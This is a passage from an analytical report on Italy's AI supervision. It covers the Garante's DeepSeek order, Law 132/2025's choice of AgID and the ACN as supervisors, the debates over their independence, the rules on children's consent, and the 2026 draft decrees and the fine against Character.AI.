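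It is not clear whether the €150 million plan grew into this larger fund or was separate. *Corporate Venture Capital Fund for AI start-ups* (2025), an entry in the OECD's international database of AI policies, does not settle the question. It describes a CDP-backed fund in almost the same words that Reuters used in May 2023, but the entry's title limits the fund to start-ups developing products for the public sector, a restriction absent from the reports of Butti's speech. In October 2025, *Il Giornale* reported that the new AI law provided the same sum, €1 billion, for the sector and that Butti was also considering a guarantee fund.

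### The order against DeepSeek

On 30 January 2025, the Garante issued another urgent order against a chatbot, this time to the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, which had just become one of the most downloaded apps in the world. The Garante used the same power as against OpenAI, Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, and the limitation again took effect immediately.

This time the Garante asked for information before acting. On 28 January it gave the companies 20 days to explain what personal data they collected, where they obtained it, why and on what legal basis they used it, and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient and issued its order before the 20 days were up. Having no European office did not exempt the companies, because the GDPR also covers companies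 outside the EU that offer services to people inside it.

OpenAI had quickly offered to cooperate with the Garante in 2023, which gave the two sides something to negotiate. DeepSeek's makers denied that they had to answer to the Garante, although their app had disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores on 29 January 2025, the day before the Garante's order.

The Garante was therefore broadly consistent, and more careful in its procedure the second time. The government's consistency is harder to judge because it is unclear whether any minister objected to the DeepSeek order. Salvini argued in 2023 that regulators should control new technology but not block it, and that argument would apply equally to a Chinese chatbot. But a minister could have opposed the ChatGPT order and accepted the DeepSeek one without a double standard, since OpenAI was willing to cooperate and DeepSeek's makers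 rejected the law.

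## Who supervises AI in Italy, and whether the block explains the choice

When the Garante acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, the Senate was already examining a government bill to make two agencies under the prime minister's office Italy's main AI supervisors. The Garante had asked for the role itself. Parliament passed the bill in September 2025 as Law 132/2025. The bill came after the ChatGPT block, so one might suspect that the government passed over the Garante because of it.

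### From the expert committee to Law 132/2025

A government decree of 13 October 2023 formally established the group of experts that Butti had announced in May 2023 as a committee. The committee wrote an Italian AI strategy for 2024 to 2026. The government published the strategy in July 2024, according to a later decree of the prime minister's office (Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri, 2026).

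The cabinet approved an AI bill in April 2024, without waiting for the strategy, and sent it to the Senate on 20 May. The news site Business24 listed the bill's five subjects as the national strategy, the national authorities, measures to promote AI, copyright and criminal penalties. The bill was meant to accompany the AI Act in areas left to national law, without overlapping with it. *Protezione dei dati personali e intelligenza artificiale*, Cappai's legal study of how Italy should supervise AI, reports that the official impact assessment set two aims, to make Italy more competitive and to ensure that people could rely on AI and use it responsibly.

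Meloni and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, formally proposed the bill, as the Senate's printed copy shows. The Senate approved it on 20 March 2025, the Chamber of Deputies amended it on 25 June, and the Senate gave final approval on 17 September. The law took effect on 10 October.

### What AgID, the ACN and the Garante do

The AI Act requires each member state to name at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that check whether certain high-risk AI systems meet the rules. A market surveillance authority supervises the systems and can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall one.

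Article 20 of the law, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), makes AgID the notifying authority and tasks it with promoting AI innovation. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) becomes the market surveillance authority, with powers to inspect and punish. It is also Italy's single point of contact with the EU. The two agencies jointly run "sandboxes", controlled settings where companies can test AI systems. Three financial regulators, the Bank of Italy, CONSOB and IVASS, supervise certain uses of AI in finance.

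A coordination committee in the prime minister's office brings together the heads of the two agencies and of Butti's department, but the Garante is not a member. The financial regulators attend when the committee discusses their subjects.

Under the same article, the Garante keeps its existing powers, so it can still investigate and fine AI companies under the GDPR. Another part of the law relies on those powers. Organisations that want to use health data for some kinds of AI research must notify the Garante, and may start after 30 days unless it blocks them.

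### The dispute over independence

On 25 March 2024, before the cabinet approved the bill, the Garante wrote to Parliament and the government to make its case for supervising AI. It argued that AI affects fundamental rights so deeply that the authorities supervising it should meet strict standards of independence. It also pointed to its experience with automated decisions, which the GDPR already regulates. According to Cappai, the Garante also argued that a single authority would avoid conflicts over who was responsible and spare companies and public bodies duplicate paperwork.

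The AI Act gave the Garante another argument. Article 74(8) covers high-risk AI used in law enforcement, border control, justice and democratic processes. It requires states to assign supervision of these systems to a data protection authority, or to another body that meets the conditions in Directive 2016/680, the EU law on personal data in policing. Stanzione cited this rule on 3 July 2024, when he presented the Garante's annual report at the Chamber of Deputies. He said that making the Garante the authority for the whole AI Act would be the most coherent choice. Razzante (2024), in *Il Garante*, took this as veiled criticism of the government.

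A month later, the Garante issued a formal opinion on the bill that was favourable overall but made four requests about supervision. It asked to be consulted on the national strategy, to have a permanent seat on the coordination committee, to exchange files with the two agencies and give opinions on cases involving personal data, and to be named explicitly as the authority for the sensitive uses that the AI Act reserves. The final law contains none of these changes.

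The European Commission also raised the question of independence on 5 November 2024, when it sent Italy a "detailed opinion", a formal objection to a draft national law to which the government must respond. The Hermes Center (2025), an Italian digital rights group, reported that the Commission had told Italy to meet the standard of independence in Directive 2016/680. The group applied this to Italy's AI authorities in general, but the AI Act requires that standard only for the sensitive uses in Article 74(8). For other uses, Article 70 requires authorities to exercise their powers independently, impartially and without bias.

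That looser wording probably leaves room for government agencies. Cappai concludes that AgID and the ACN may be independent enough for the AI Act, though they are certainly not independent authorities in the Italian sense. The prime minister appoints the ACN's director general and can dismiss him, whereas no minister can remove a member of the Garante. Cappai objects mainly to the coordination committee, arguing that agencies and independent authorities should coordinate enforcement somewhere neutral, away from the prime minister's office.

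Article 23 of Law 132/2025 authorises up to €1 billion of public investment in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies, and gives the ACN representatives on the governing bodies of the investment funds. This creates another problem, because the agency that inspects and fines AI companies also helps govern funds that may own shares in them.

The opposition wanted a different solution from the Garante's. In September 2024, Basso, Boccia and colleagues (2024) proposed a new national authority in *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l'intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie*. The Democratic Party's deputies (Deputati PD) argued that a government agency should not manage AI, whoever was prime minister.

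### The reasons the government gave

In their October 2025 interview, Astorri asked Butti why the government had picked AgID and the ACN over another body. Butti called it "a political choice" to use two agencies within the prime minister's office that had specific skills. AgID was already helping public offices adopt AI, he said, and the ACN already dealt with cybersecurity. He compared the decision with Spain's, although Spain had created a new agency for the purpose. Other authorities, such as the communications regulator AGCOM, would keep their existing powers.

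This explains why the agencies were suitable, but not why the Garante was less suitable. The Garante also had relevant skills and had already investigated ChatGPT. Butti called the decision "a political choice" but did not say what the political considerations were.

### Whether the block influenced the choice

Meloni, Nordio and Butti are not known to have cited the 2023 block as a reason for choosing the agencies. Parliament debated the bill for well over a year, so a minister or a member of the majority may have cited it there. Without such a statement, the evidence that the block influenced the choice is circumstantial.

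Some of the evidence that the block explains the choice is reasonable. The block had shown that the Garante was willing to act quickly and alone against a major AI company, and a government that wanted to attract AI investment could have seen this as a risk. Cappai uses the OpenAI case to show that a data protection authority can lean towards strict protection where another supervisor might give more weight to innovation, but he does not claim that this was the government's motive. The law also denied the Garante a seat on the coordination committee, even though granting one would have been a small concession.

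Neither the Garante nor AGCOM got a seat, though only the Garante had blocked ChatGPT. The law preserves both authorities' existing powers and gives them no new ones. This looks more like a general preference for government agencies than a punishment of the Garante.

The government's other appointments also suggest that it used government agencies except where EU law required an independent authority. In September 2023, less than six months after the block, it made AGCOM the coordinator for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires that coordinator to be completely independent. It chose AgID for the Data Governance Act, an EU law on data sharing with looser requirements. Denmark, Spain and Germany also gave AI supervision to government agencies, as Cappai notes, and none of them had blocked ChatGPT.

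There are three other explanations to compare with the block:

- **The AI Act.** Italy had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, whatever had happened to ChatGPT. This explains why the government needed a law on the subject, but not why it chose these agencies.
- **National security.** The law calls cybersecurity an "essential precondition" for AI, and it exempts AI work by the intelligence services, the armed forces and the ACN itself when they carry it out for national security. The ACN fits that approach better than the Garante does. Butti had also supported creating a national cybersecurity agency before he entered government, so his support for the idea did not begin with the block.
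- **Industrial policy.** Article 5 tells public authorities to promote AI in order to increase Italy's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". AgID's role combines promotion with oversight of the organisations that check AI systems. The Garante, whose job is to protect people's data, would have been an odd choice to promote an industry.

The text of the law directly supports security and industrial policy as explanations for the choice of supervisor, but not the block. The block could still have contributed alongside them, since a minister who wanted a supervisor friendlier to industry might have had the ChatGPT case in mind.

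The choice would also have been a poor way to prevent another block. The Garante issued its 2023 order under the GDPR, and Law 132/2025 could not take that power away. The AI Act also lets national market surveillance authorities temporarily ban or restrict an AI system if a company fails to correct it. In Italy that power now belongs mainly to the ACN, an agency under the prime minister. The choice of an Italian supervisor matters less for ChatGPT, because the European Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models behind such chatbots.

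### Age checks in 2023 and the rule on under-14s

Child protection is one area where the law might have copied the Garante's demands. In March 2023 the Garante complained that OpenAI did not check users' ages, and its April conditions required an age gate followed by a plan for real verification. Article 4 of Law 132/2025 requires parental consent for children under 14 to use AI technologies and for any resulting processing of their data. Those aged 14 to 17 can consent to the processing themselves if the information about it is easy to find and understand.

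The two sets of rules would treat three young users as follows:

| Age of user | OpenAI's rules after the 2023 order | Law 132/2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | No access | Access with a parent's consent |
| 13 | Access after confirming a parent's consent | Access with a parent's consent |
| 15 | Access after confirming a parent's consent | Can consent to data processing alone |

The law is more permissive than the Garante's order for a 12-year-old or a 15-year-old, although a company can set a higher minimum age in its terms. It covers AI technologies in general, while the order concerned one service. The law is also vaguer about enforcement, since Article 4 does not specify how a company should check a child's age or a parent's consent.

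Italy set the age limit at 14 in 2018, five years before the ChatGPT case, so the limit did not come from that case. The GDPR lets each country choose an age between 13 and 16 at which children can consent to online services using their data. An earlier text of the bill, published by the Senato della Repubblica, required parental consent for under-14s but did not mention the GDPR in that rule. The final version mentions it and extends the requirement to the processing of children's data.

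Under Article 3, Italy's AI law creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU AI Act, which contains no general rule on parental consent. The law's parental consent requirement may therefore depend largely on data protection law, which the Garante enforces. The block may have made politicians more aware of children's use of chatbots, but their rule is closer to Italy's existing age of consent for data processing than to the order to OpenAI.

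### The decrees and the Garante's position in late 2026

Law 132/2025 left many details to later decrees. The cabinet gave preliminary approval to two draft decrees on 10 June 2026, according to noze's *AI* (2026), an article on an Italian technology company's website. One covers the authorities' powers and AI training, and the other covers police use of biometric data, civil liability and a new criminal offence.

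The draft on the authorities gives the Garante part of what it had requested. It names the Garante as a market surveillance authority, but only for the uses in Article 74(8) of the AI Act. The Act would also have allowed the government to choose another body with the same guarantees of independence. Under the draft, the two agencies must also coordinate with the Garante and share relevant information with it.

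The Garante approved the draft on 14 July, subject to four conditions, in its *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026). It asked for the power to issue guidelines in its new field, a power the draft gave to the agencies and financial regulators. It wanted its usual procedure to apply to fines, including the rules on where the money goes. It asked the government to clarify who would be liable when the Garante assessed whether an AI system met the rules. It also objected that the draft left it out of sandbox projects involving personal data, contrary to the AI Act.

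The draft provides no extra public funding, and the Garante said its budget was already too small for its many tasks. The practical case for making it Italy's main AI supervisor was therefore weaker, unless Parliament also gave it more staff and money.

Critics also renewed their objection to the agencies. Numerico (2026), a philosopher of technology at Roma Tre University, told the Chamber's transport committee in *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull'atto del Governo n. 421* that AgID and the ACN lacked the autonomy from government that the AI Act requires. Numerico also warned that complicated procedures and inadequate funding could slow the agencies down.

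According to noze's *AG 421* (2026), the committees' opinion was due by 16 August and would not bind the government. The government was supposed to adopt the decrees by October, but it is unclear whether it did, so the Garante's new role under the AI Act may not have taken effect yet.

The Garante's powers under the GDPR do not depend on the decrees. On 9 July 2026, it announced a €158,000 fine against Character Technologies, the American company behind Character.AI, a service that lets users, including minors, create and chat with virtual characters. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported that the Garante had found shortcomings in the information given to users, the safeguards for minors and the age checks. The company had also been late in assessing the risks to personal data and in appointing a representative in the EU.

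Two of these findings, on information and age checks, closely resemble the 2023 complaints against OpenAI. Companies must appoint a representative only if they have no establishment in the EU, which suggests that Character Technologies had no lead authority elsewhere to take over the case. OpenAI now has a lead authority in Ireland. For a company like OpenAI, the one-stop-shop limits what the Garante can do far more than Law 132/2025 does.
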